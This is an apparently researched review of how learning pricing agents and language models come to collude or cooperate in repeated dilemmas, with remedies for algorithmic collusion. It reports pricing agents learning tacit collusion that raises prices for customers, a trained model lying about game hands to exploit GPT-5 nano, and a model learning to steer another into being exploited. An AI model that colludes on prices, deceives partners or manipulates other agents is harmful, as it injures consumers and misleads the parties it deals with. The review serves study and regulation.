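| Start | | | 1.00 and 0.90 | 1.00 and 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 and 0.95 | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.85 and 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.86 | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
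| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.87 and 0.83 | 0.87 and 0.83 |

A's experiment leaves B with no customers, so B's estimate for the high price drops and B switches to the low price. In round 2 the same thing happens to A, and the two agents now hold identical estimates. Both charge the low price and earn 0.625 each until their estimate for the low price falls below 0.85. Then they raise their prices in the same round.

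The estimate of 0.85 is far too high at that moment, because a shop that raised its price alone would earn nothing. Neither agent finds this out, since the other raises its price too. From then on, each agent earns 1 in every round at the high price, so the two raise each other's estimates without any threat, agreement or memory.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between independent learners "spontaneous coupling". As with the memoryless agents described earlier, it depends on uneven updating, and more exploration can remove it, though the amount needed may be large. In their version of the dilemma, when a player gives up 0.2 by cooperating and the other gains 1.8, agents with matching starting values may keep cooperating unless they explore at least two thirds of the time.

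Other short-sighted learners may produce similar results. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) studies two firms that maximise only current profit and try to model how the other's price responds to their own.

### Learning about prices not charged

The agents in the table above update only the estimate for the price they charged, which computer scientists call asynchronous updating. Under synchronous updating, an agent also works out what every other price would have earned against the price its rival charged, and updates all its estimates.

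Suppose the two shops start from the same estimates as before but update synchronously. While both charge 2, each calculates that a price of 0.5 would have earned 1.25. After three rounds, each shop's estimate for the low price passes 1 and both switch to that price. From then on, each calculates that a price of 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for the high price keeps falling and neither shop raises its price again. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents that learn equally fast about every action end up playing the dominant action, if there is one.

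Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in a market with 100 possible prices. The firms sold identical products that cost 2 to supply, customers would pay up to 10, and the agents gave future profits no weight. Synchronous agents quickly reached prices just above 2, while asynchronous agents settled on much higher prices. With five firms, even asynchronous agents showed little tendency to price above the competitive level.

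Perfect synchronous updating requires a firm to know how many customers it would have had at every other price. Asker and colleagues also tested agents that knew only that demand does not rise with price. A shop that sells ten units at $7, for example, can infer that it would have sold at least ten at $6. This knowledge lowered prices far more effectively than random exploration did.

When agents gave weight to future profits and remembered the last prices, those that updated synchronously charged well below what asynchronous agents did, but still above the competitive level. Retaliation explained part of this excess, but Asker and colleagues attribute a significant amount to something else, because much of it remained when agents could not respond to past prices.

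That conclusion is at odds with the simulations that began the debate. When Calvano and colleagues removed their agents' memory, the profit gain fell to only slightly more than rounding prices would produce. In a later reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the agents explore. Asker and colleagues' main simulations started with high estimates of each price's payoff, which make agents keep trying a price until its estimate falls below another's. They argue that asynchronous agents learn genuine collusion when exploration is random.

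I think there is strong evidence that retaliation explains the profit gain in the 2020 simulations, because removing either the agents' memory or most of the weight they put on future profits eliminated nearly all of it. I wouldn't assume the same of agents that explore differently.

### Whether exploration stops

In a related critique, Abada, Lambin and co-authors argue that high prices can be a mistake that becomes permanent when agents stop exploring before they have learned how profitable undercutting is. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, report that the Q-learning agents in this work did not collude when they explored enough.

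The results of the 2020 simulations count against part of the critique. Profit gains tended to be largest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate. Agents that explored more were also more likely to play best replies, so simple mistakes should have become rarer. But exploration always faded eventually, so the simulations do not show what happens when it continues.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied the question mathematically, using bandit algorithms in the repeated dilemma. A bandit algorithm tracks the average reward of each action and knows nothing about rivals or past prices. The result depends on how the two agents explore:

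- If both keep exploring at a constant rate, they never settle on the high price in the long run.
- If exploration fades or stops, they sometimes do.
- If both use the same deterministic algorithm, they always do.

In the simplest case, two identical deterministic agents receive identical rewards and so make the same choice in every round. Each therefore learns only what happens when both charge the high price or both charge the low one, and the high price looks better.

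Random exploration breaks this pattern. If the two shops choose between 0.5 and 2 independently and at random, the high price earns an average of 0.5 and the low price 0.94. By the formula in Douglas and colleagues, if the agents' choices match at the same rate for both prices, the high price looks better only when that rate exceeds 77%.

When agents explore at random for a fixed time and then commit to one price, longer exploration makes such a coincidence less likely. For the two shops, the researchers' approximation implies that every 16 extra rounds of exploration reduce the probability of collusion to about a tenth of what it was.

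The first result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents kept exploring and still cooperated much of the time, but the two papers study different learners and define collusion differently. The bandits average all their past rewards equally, so their estimates eventually settle, while Q-learning agents with a constant learning rate give old rewards less and less weight. Douglas and colleagues count agents as colluding only if both permanently prefer the high price, which excludes cycling in and out of cooperation. They also cite Dolgopolov (2024), which mathematically describes the outcomes that a broader class of memoryless Q-learning agents reaches in the dilemma.

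Starting conditions also matter. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, points out that memoryless agents can defect for long periods, because they stop only if both try cooperating at about the same time. In Compte's simulations, each firm could add a fixed bonus to its agent's estimate of the value of cooperating, and firms that chose the bonus purely for their own profit often ended up colluding more. A company could arrive at such a bonus by routinely testing different versions of its agent, without intending to collude.

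Collusion of this kind may be rare among real sellers, who use a variety of programs. Bichler and colleagues tested several common bandit algorithms and found high prices with only some of them, and only when all sellers used the same version. When sellers used different algorithms, prices soon became competitive.

### How long collusion takes to learn

At a middling level of exploration, the Q-learning agents of 2020 needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take about 16 years. *Artificial Collusion* argues on similar grounds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm.

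Two points weaken this objection. Prices started to rise well before the agents settled, and firms can train agents in a simulated market before using them. But according to Bichler and colleagues, a 2022 study by Eschenbaum and co-authors found that collusion broke down when agents moved from the market they trained in to a different one.

### Collusion among trading agents

The same two causes can appear in financial markets under different conditions. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) simulates Q-learning agents that know an asset's true value and trade on it. Large orders push the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. The agents therefore collude by trading less than they would under competition.

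In the first kind of collusion, agents watch the price. If it moves more than restrained trading would explain, they trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits. This threat works only if agents can tell from the price when one of them has traded too aggressively. They can't when other investors' random orders move the price a lot. The threat also fails when the price is already close to the true value, because little profit is left to protect.

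The second kind comes from uneven learning. Suppose a large order is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 10, for an average gain of 10, while a small order reliably earns 5. An agent that loses on its first large order may rarely try another, so its estimate of what large orders earn stays too low. An agent that gains will keep placing large orders until its estimate falls to about 10. Because agents correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, they all end up trading too cautiously.

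Dou and colleagues call the first kind, collusion through threats, "artificial intelligence" and the second kind "artificial stupidity". The first kind weakened when there were more agents or when the agents gave the future less weight, as the theory predicts. The second kind appeared in markets where threats could not work, provided the agents used equally simple algorithms.

### Language models that set prices

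A language model may also charge a high price because it has learned from human writing that price wars hurt everyone involved. Neither γ nor the exploration rate of a Q-learning agent represents this habit, so the profit gains above are a poor basis for forecasting what language models will do. The earlier experiments, where models cooperated often but responded little to the continuation probability, suggest that the horizon may affect language models less than Q-learning agents. A developer can test this by running the same market with several horizons.

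### Remedies for each kind of collusion

A remedy that works against retaliation may do nothing about learning errors, and the reverse is also true.

| Remedy | Effect on collusion through retaliation | Effect on high prices from learning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Giving later rounds less weight | Should weaken it; the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% in the 2020 simulations | Need not help; these errors occur even at γ = 0 |
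| Hiding past prices from the agents | Prevents retaliation if agents price simultaneously and cannot infer a rival's price | Need not help; agents without memory make these errors |
| Estimating profits at prices not charged | Lowers prices, but not to the competitive level | Removes the errors if the estimates are accurate |
| Continued random exploration | Collusion can survive, as it did in the dilemma with 5% exploration | Works for bandits that average all rewards; Q-learning agents may need very high rates |
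| More sellers | Weakens it; the profit gain was 56% with four firms | Weakens it; little remained with five firms |

Online marketplaces can also make undercutting more rewarding. Klein describes simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest in which a platform displayed sellers prominently for longer if they cut their prices. This raises the gain from defecting, T − R, and therefore the discount factor that collusion requires. Both customers and the platform benefited in the simulations.

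Competition law currently offers less help. American and European law require evidence of an agreement or concerted practice, and *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) notes that no jurisdiction has punished collusion that independent algorithms learned on their own. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that existing law could apply because algorithms collude only if firms coordinate their settings, which amounts to an explicit agreement. Klein's results cast doubt on whether this coordination is necessary, since agents with different learning rates produced similar outcomes.

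The computer scientist Jason Hartline proposes allowing only "no swap regret" algorithms, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. A seller using one could not, in hindsight, have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. If all sellers use such algorithms, prices become competitive. But if only one does, its rival can keep prices high by choosing its own at random, with fixed probabilities that favour high prices. The rival never responds to anyone, so it makes no threat, and neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm.

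A developer who controls the training can combine two of the remedies by giving the future no weight and updating the agents' estimates for every price. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, agents trained this way converged on competitive prices. Because the agents ignored future profits, the threat of retaliation did not deter them from cutting prices, and the additional updates corrected errors that would otherwise have kept prices high.

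## Training language models in repeated dilemmas

In the published experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning erodes the many cooperative habits that language models pick up from human writing, even at payoffs and discount factors that would support cooperation. One might have expected these habits to make language models easier to train towards cooperation than Q-learning agents.

### Three games with one outcome

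Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games of ten rounds each:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.9. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that models could not simply repeat what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent, and both can see all the values. Here too γ was 0.9.
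- **Trust-and-Split**, in which the agents divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message before making its claim. Here γ was 0.96.

In the two splitting games, when the agents' claims add up to more than the items available, they share the items in proportion to their claims. If both agents claim all ten coins in Trust-and-Split, each gets five, worth 50 points to the winner of the hand and 5 to the loser. If the loser had claimed nothing, the winner would have had 100 points. So by claiming all ten, the loser gains 5 points but reduces the winner's score by 50. Since the hands are random, two cooperative agents average 50 points each per round, and two greedy ones average 27.5.

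The prompts included an instruction to maximise total points but not the number of rounds. The models could see earlier rounds, so they could count how many had been played. Both players used the same weights, and training adjusted only added weights equal to about 0.1% of the model's size. The training method was a version of GRPO that compared the discounted rewards following each move with those at the same point in parallel games.

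In the dilemma, every model at first earned more than mutual defection gives, then drifted down to that level. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands and then claimed every coin. Piche and colleagues do not say how many random seeds they used for these runs.

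These games favour cooperation, according to the earlier measures. At γ = 0.9, the dilemma has a basin size of 0.06, and experienced people would cooperate in the first round of such a game about 83% of the time. In Trust-and-Split, an agent loses 22.5 points on average from one round of mutual greed, more than four times what the loser of a hand gains by being greedy.

### How much the fixed length explains

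Each game had a fixed length of ten rounds, so the agents could have learned to defect in the last round and then in each earlier one. Piche and colleagues also tried random lengths and noticed no difference, but they published no figures. Two other experiments are more informative because their agents could not count down to a last round.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma models on a 20-round dilemma with five random seeds. Each model had its own weights. Its prompt contained only the rules and the most recent pair of moves, so it did not show which round was being played. The models still ended in mutual defection.

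Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, removed the last round. Each of their agents was a set of five probabilities rather than a language model, with one probability for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. With so few numbers, the researchers could calculate the exact value of an infinitely repeated game at γ = 0.96 and adjust each agent in the direction that raised its own value. Over 50 runs, the agents averaged −1.98 a round, where mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −2.

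The learning rule can therefore produce the drift without a last round, but the fixed length may still have affected the language models. If the fixed length made cooperation unravel, defection would have appeared in round ten first and then spread to earlier rounds, whereas the learning rule could produce it in all rounds at once. The average rewards that Piche and colleagues plot cannot distinguish these two patterns. Their models also played against copies of themselves, so each update changed both players. No published experiment with language models varies the ending, the learning rule and the choice of partner one at a time.

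### Why weak reciprocity leads to defection

GRPO and the methods in the other two experiments are policy-gradient methods. They adjust the probability of each move to raise the agent's expected reward, taking the partner's current behaviour as given. Whether a small increase in cooperation raises that reward therefore depends on how strongly the partner reciprocates now, not on how it could learn to respond.

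Two agents play the dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cooperates with probability 0.55 if the other cooperated in the previous round and 0.45 if the other defected, so each cooperates half the time. Defecting instead of cooperating gains an agent 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, an average of 1.5. It also makes the other agent 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round. The other's cooperation is worth 3 points to an agent that cooperates and 4 to one that defects, an average of 3.5. At γ = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3.5 ≈ 0.32 points.

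Defecting is clearly better, and raising γ to 1 would increase the loss only to 0.35. The agents' later reactions to each other shrink or enlarge the difference but never reverse it. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of identical agents.

| Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Gain now from defecting | Expected loss next round, γ = 0.9 | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
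| 55% | 45% | 1.5 | 0.32 | Defection |
| 70% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.26 | Defection |
| 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.89 | Cooperation |
| 95% | 85% | 1.94 | 0.28 | Defection |

The last row may be the closest to an untrained language model. Such a model can earn high rewards against its copy by cooperating almost regardless of what the copy does, but the copy then has little reason to cooperate. A high cooperation rate before training is therefore no protection if little of that cooperation depends on what the copy does.

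Training doesn't strengthen weak reciprocity either. In the first row, defecting is better by the same amount whether the partner has just cooperated or defected, so training lowers the probability of cooperating in both cases. Sharper retaliation would help an agent only by teaching its partner to cooperate, and the update ignores this effect because it treats the partner as fixed.

In general, if both agents cooperate with probability c overall, training favours cooperation only when the difference between the two probabilities exceeds

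[c(T − R) + (1 − c)(P − S)] / {γ[c(R − S) + (1 − c)(T − P)]}

In the game above, this gives 0.48 for c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The formula assumes that each agent responds only to the other's last move and that another round always follows.

### Why Q-learning can end differently

Q-learning agents with memory also learn to defect at first, but they often return to cooperation. One reason is that, once exploration has faded, a small change in one estimate can switch a Q-learning agent's response from never cooperating to always cooperating. Its partner then faces full reciprocity instead of a difference of 10 points. A policy-gradient agent has to pass through all the weaker degrees of reciprocity first, and defection earns more at those levels.

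The other reason is that the outdated estimates described earlier can lead a Q-learning agent to try cooperating again after a spell of mutual defection. A policy-gradient agent keeps no separate estimate of this kind that could lead it back to cooperation. Once its probability of cooperating is near zero, its rare attempts to cooperate with a defecting partner earn less than usual.

The contrast has exceptions. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1996 study by Sandholm and Crites in which two Q-learning agents also ended in mutual defection. The payoffs matter too. In the dilemmas used by Piche and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues, and Weis and colleagues, T − R equals R − P, so win-stay, lose-shift could be an equilibrium only at δ = 1. Q-learning agents that explored a lot relied heavily on that strategy and mostly defected in the games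 with R = 32, where it cannot be an equilibrium.

Trust-and-Split is a better test of the learning rule because a single round of punishment can sustain cooperation under its payoffs, yet ordinary training still produced greed. A clean comparison would require training both kinds of learner on the same payoffs, such as those of the dilemma with R = 48.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

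Opponent shaping is the name for methods that add what ordinary training leaves out, the effect of an agent's behaviour on what its partner learns. The first was LOLA, short for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", which Foerster and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper. Let V₁ be agent 1's expected reward, θ₁ the numbers that set its behaviour and θ₂ those that set its partner's. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts it to increase

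V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that an ordinary learner in the partner's place would take next. That step depends on θ₁. If agent 1 starts to retaliate more sharply, the partner's next step will be towards more cooperation, and the LOLA calculation credits agent 1 with the benefit.

In the same infinitely repeated dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the payoff for full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. When a LOLA agent faced an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, so an agent whose partner is an ordinary learner gains by switching to LOLA.

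The basic version of LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters, and Piche and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. *COLA* (2022) also points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents train together.

Shaping does not always lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to influence another that was learning in the ordinary way. The first model's weights changed only after it had seen its partner go through several updates, and it learned to steer the partner into being exploited.

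### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a cheaper way to get a similar effect. Their method, Advantage Alignment, assumes that the partner is trying to maximise its own reward and is more likely to choose moves with higher long-run value. It uses each agent's advantage, which is how much better a round's moves were for that agent than its average in the same situation. Ordinary training scores agent 1's move in round t by its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

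A¹ₜ + βγ × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ

The added term has four parts:

- **A²ₜ** is the partner's advantage in the current round. It is positive if the agent's move helped the partner.
- **The sum** measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds. It is positive if the partner has mostly treated it well.
- **γ^(t−k)** gives distant rounds less weight. This matches the logic of retaliation, since a partner choosing its move in round k cares about round t only to that extent.
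- **β** sets the strength of the whole term, and the γ beside it reduces that strength further.

If the partner has treated the agent well, the product rewards moves that help the partner. If not, it rewards moves that hurt it.

To see the effect, take two agents that cooperate half the time at random, with no reciprocity at all, in the dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for this game. In round 2, the average scores for cooperating are:

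| Partner's move in round 1 | Ordinary score | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.75 | +1.24 | +0.49 |
| Defected | −0.75 | −1.24 | −1.99 |

Ordinary training discourages cooperation whether the other agent has just cooperated or defected. With the added term, training encourages cooperation after the other agent cooperates and discourages it even more after the other agent defects, which pushes both agents towards tit-for-tat.

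The added term disappears at γ = 0, and in this example it is large enough to favor cooperation only when γ is above 0.70. A developer can lower that figure by raising β. Piche and colleagues also list the γ in the added term as a separate setting from the ordinary discount factor, although they gave both the same value. How much cooperation Advantage Alignment produces therefore depends on these extra settings as well as the shadow of the future, so a forecaster cannot predict it from the thresholds alone.

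### Results with Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues first tested the method on small networks. In 16-round dilemmas with γ = 0.9, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a harder game, seven agents harvested apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The best of ten trained agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and no other method scored above 0.94.

Piche and colleagues then applied it to language models, keeping the games at ten rounds. Averaged over eight seeds, the results depended on the partner:

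- **Copies of themselves.** The agents cooperated almost fully in the dilemma and reached about 86% of the cooperative payoff in Split No-Comm.
- **Unconditional cooperators.** The agents cooperated with them, although exploiting them would have earned more.
- **Unconditional defectors.** In the dilemma, the agents lost only the first round and then defected. In Split No-Comm, too, their rewards fell only slightly.
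- **Greedy learners.** In Trust-and-Split, the agents almost always answered models trained in the ordinary way with greed of their own.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards. These models cooperated perfectly with each other, but the greedy models took everything from them.

A harder test is to train a new agent against one that has already been trained. Piche and colleagues did this in Trust-and-Split, using ordinary training for the new agent. After about 150 training steps, it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes by lying about which hand beat which. Against Advantage Alignment agents, it learned to cooperate because nothing else earned more. Ordinary training can therefore lead to cooperation when the partner already reciprocates strongly, as the calculation above implies. The first test used a single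 random seed, and the second used only the six Advantage Alignment agents that had learned to cooperate.

The other two of the eight seeds failed to reach high joint rewards, possibly because their agents fell into mutual defection early and could not get out. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, and Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect on agents already in equilibrium.

To reduce this risk, Piche and colleagues kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent and drew the partner from it in half of the games. Earlier versions may still cooperate sometimes, which gives the agent something to reciprocate. The buffer made no noticeable difference to ordinary training, so varied past partners did not produce cooperation without the added term. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from ordinary training with varied partners, but their partners were random programs, many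 of which responded to the agent's moves in ways that its earlier versions might not.

Developers should be wary of using Advantage Alignment where cooperation harms others. Two shops that reciprocated in the same way would keep prices high and punish each other for any cut.

### What nobody has varied

Training language models on the same dilemma with several values of the discount factor γ, or several episode lengths, would help with forecasting, but no 2026 study appears to have done this. Part of the reason is that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and researchers rarely try anything else, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied a discount factor and found that most models cooperated more when it was higher, but it apparently stated the factor in the prompt and did not train with it.

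Such a study would have to separate γ's effect on patience from its effect on how much agents talk. Ma and colleagues show that when γ applies to every turn, an extra turn that changes nothing still reduces the value of all later rewards. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces it by 5%. In a negotiation where agents can send as many messages as they like, a lower γ would therefore discourage talking as well as patience. Fixing the number of messages per round, as in Trust-and-Split, avoids this problem.

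Until someone runs that study, the best guide is how strongly a model reciprocates before training. In the worked example with T = 60, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 15, a model that cooperates about half the time would need a difference of 0.55 between its two cooperation probabilities at γ = 0.7, and 0.43 at γ = 0.9. A developer can measure this difference by having the model play against a program that makes random moves. If the difference is well below these values, the forecast for ordinary policy-gradient training is mutual defection at both discount factors, although experienced people would cooperate about 80% of the time at γ = 0.9.

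## Telling a language model how long a game will last

A language model can play a repeated dilemma without any training on it. Researchers describe the payoffs in a prompt, state the chance of another round and ask for a move. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more as that chance rises, and so do some language models. Several recent models, however, cooperate far more in a repeated game than in a single round, but about equally often whether the chance of another round is 70% or 90%.

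### Tournaments with a shrinking future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran tournaments between language models and ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every prompt included the payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the chance that the match would end after each round, the recent moves, and an instruction to the model to maximise its total score. Matches did end at random, with a cap of 30 rounds.

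With these payoffs, the continuation probability must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to be an equilibrium and at least 0.6 for it to be risk-dominant. Cooperation can therefore be sustained when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. The table gives each model's cooperation rate over all its moves.

| Chance of ending | δ | Basin size | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) |
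|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.06 | 81% | 63% | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 80% | 47% | 87% | 77% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1 | – | – | 96% | 2% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the thresholds predict. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated on 2% of its moves. About three quarters of all moves in such matches are opening moves, so Gemini opened with cooperation in at most 3% of its matches. Retaliation against hostile opponents therefore cannot explain the result.

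GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate went up instead, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play in the shortest matches as unconditional cooperation. That may overstate the change, because when an opponent exploited the model and the match continued, it retaliated five times out of six. Longer matches give a player more occasions to retaliate, which lowers its cooperation rate even if its strategy stays the same. One change does suggest more cooperation, as GPT-4o mini went back to cooperating after exploiting an opponent 33% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, and 56% when it was 25%.

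The models also wrote a short reason for each move. In a sample of these reasons, Gemini models mentioned the horizon about 94% of the time and OpenAI models about 76%. In the sampled reasons from the shortest matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned it in 146 out of 148 and GPT-4o mini in three out of ten. In one of its reasons, GPT-4o mini cited the 75% chance of ending, then argued for cooperating because this "could foster trust" if the game went on. A written reason may not be what produced the move, but here the reasons are at least consistent with the moves.

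GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, did not respond to the change from 10% to 25%. The early experiments reviewed in *Playing Against the Machine* similarly showed little response to R.

### Six models in four games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, counting Gemini 3 Flash (2025) with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both 2025) at low reasoning effort, GPT-4o (2024), and Qwen3-30B-Instruct (2025). The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral names.

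The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
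- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

In single-round games, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected, including those that did not reason before answering. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the games, telling the models there was an 80% chance of another round. In some versions, each model kept the same partners. In others, it met new partners every round. Some of these versions showed it only the new partners' recent moves, while others also showed it the moves of those partners' earlier partners. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what each player earns if everyone defects and 100% is what each player earns if everyone cooperates.

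| Game | Single round | Same partners | New partners, with their records | New partners, with wider records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |

Repetition with the same partners helped in every game, though much less in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The averages include weaker models that others might soon replace. Tewolde and colleagues calculated that if higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones, payoffs with fixed partners would reach 99% of the cooperative level.

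Changing partners reduced cooperation, and more information about the partners' history did not help. People also cooperate less when partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a human cooperation rate of 56% with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the models it tested did not follow the human pattern. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and a Phi model's rose from 28% to 50%.

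### Seventy, eighty or ninety per cent

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the stated chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. In their game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 2 to the other's score, so the average payoff is exactly 1 plus the cooperation rate. The models can therefore be compared with a forecast for experienced people, taken from the curve that Boczoń and colleagues fitted to human data.

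| Stated chance of another round | Basin size | Forecast for people, first round | Models, same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.43 | 43% | 86% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 76% | 84% |

People should cooperate much more often at 90% than at 70%, but the models did not. Tewolde and colleagues note that in early 2026 Pal and colleagues found the same insensitivity in other models.

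The design could hide a small response to the stated probability. Every game lasted 15 rounds, whatever the prompt said, and the researchers weighted the payoffs from later rounds by the stated probability. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score at 70%, but about a third at 90%. If cooperation tends to break down during a game, this weighting raises the measured rate more at 70% than at 90%, though probably not by enough to hide a difference of 33 points.

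When partners changed every round and models saw only their partners' own moves, cooperation fell as the future grew longer, from 54% to 41% and then 32%. With the wider records, cooperation went from 47% to 36% and then 41%. There is no theoretical reason for a longer future to reduce cooperation here, and Tewolde and colleagues call the result counterintuitive.

### A stated discount factor among strangers

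In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the stated horizon made more difference. Agents took turns as donor and recipient, and no two agents met twice. A donor could pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient then told the whole group what the donor had done, in a message whose tone could range from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, self-interested agents should never give without such gossip, but with it they can sustain cooperation if γ is at least c/b, the same condition as for a fully visible reputation.

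The researchers told the models that the discount factor was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most of the eight models cooperated more as the factor rose, especially those classed as reasoning models. In their written reflections, the reasoning models considered the discount factor when deciding whether giving was worthwhile. A factor of 0.1 is below the theoretical threshold for cooperation unless the benefit of giving is at least ten times its cost, so the experiment covered a wide range of incentives.

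The models with their cooperation rates at γ = 0.99 were:

| Model | Class in the study | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off (2025) | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on (2025) | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini (2025) | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
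| Kimi-K2-Instruct (2025) | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (2025) | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The two classes are not clear-cut, because Kimi-K2-Instruct does not use extended thinking. DeepSeek-V3.1 gives a cleaner comparison because it played with thinking both on and off. The difference at γ = 0.99 was small.

Reasoning and chat models differed more clearly in games with a known last round, where theory predicts no cooperation, even with gossip. Reasoning models mostly defected, while some chat models kept cooperating at high rates. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the experiment shows more about how models respond to being told a game will be long than about how they behave in a long game.

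### Repeating a human experiment with models

The closest comparison with people comes from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, in which Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the instructions from Dal Bó's 2005 experiment comparing random and known endings. They also told each model that it was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10.

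The versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are from late 2024, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are from early 2025. The last two columns show reasoning models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used extended thinking.

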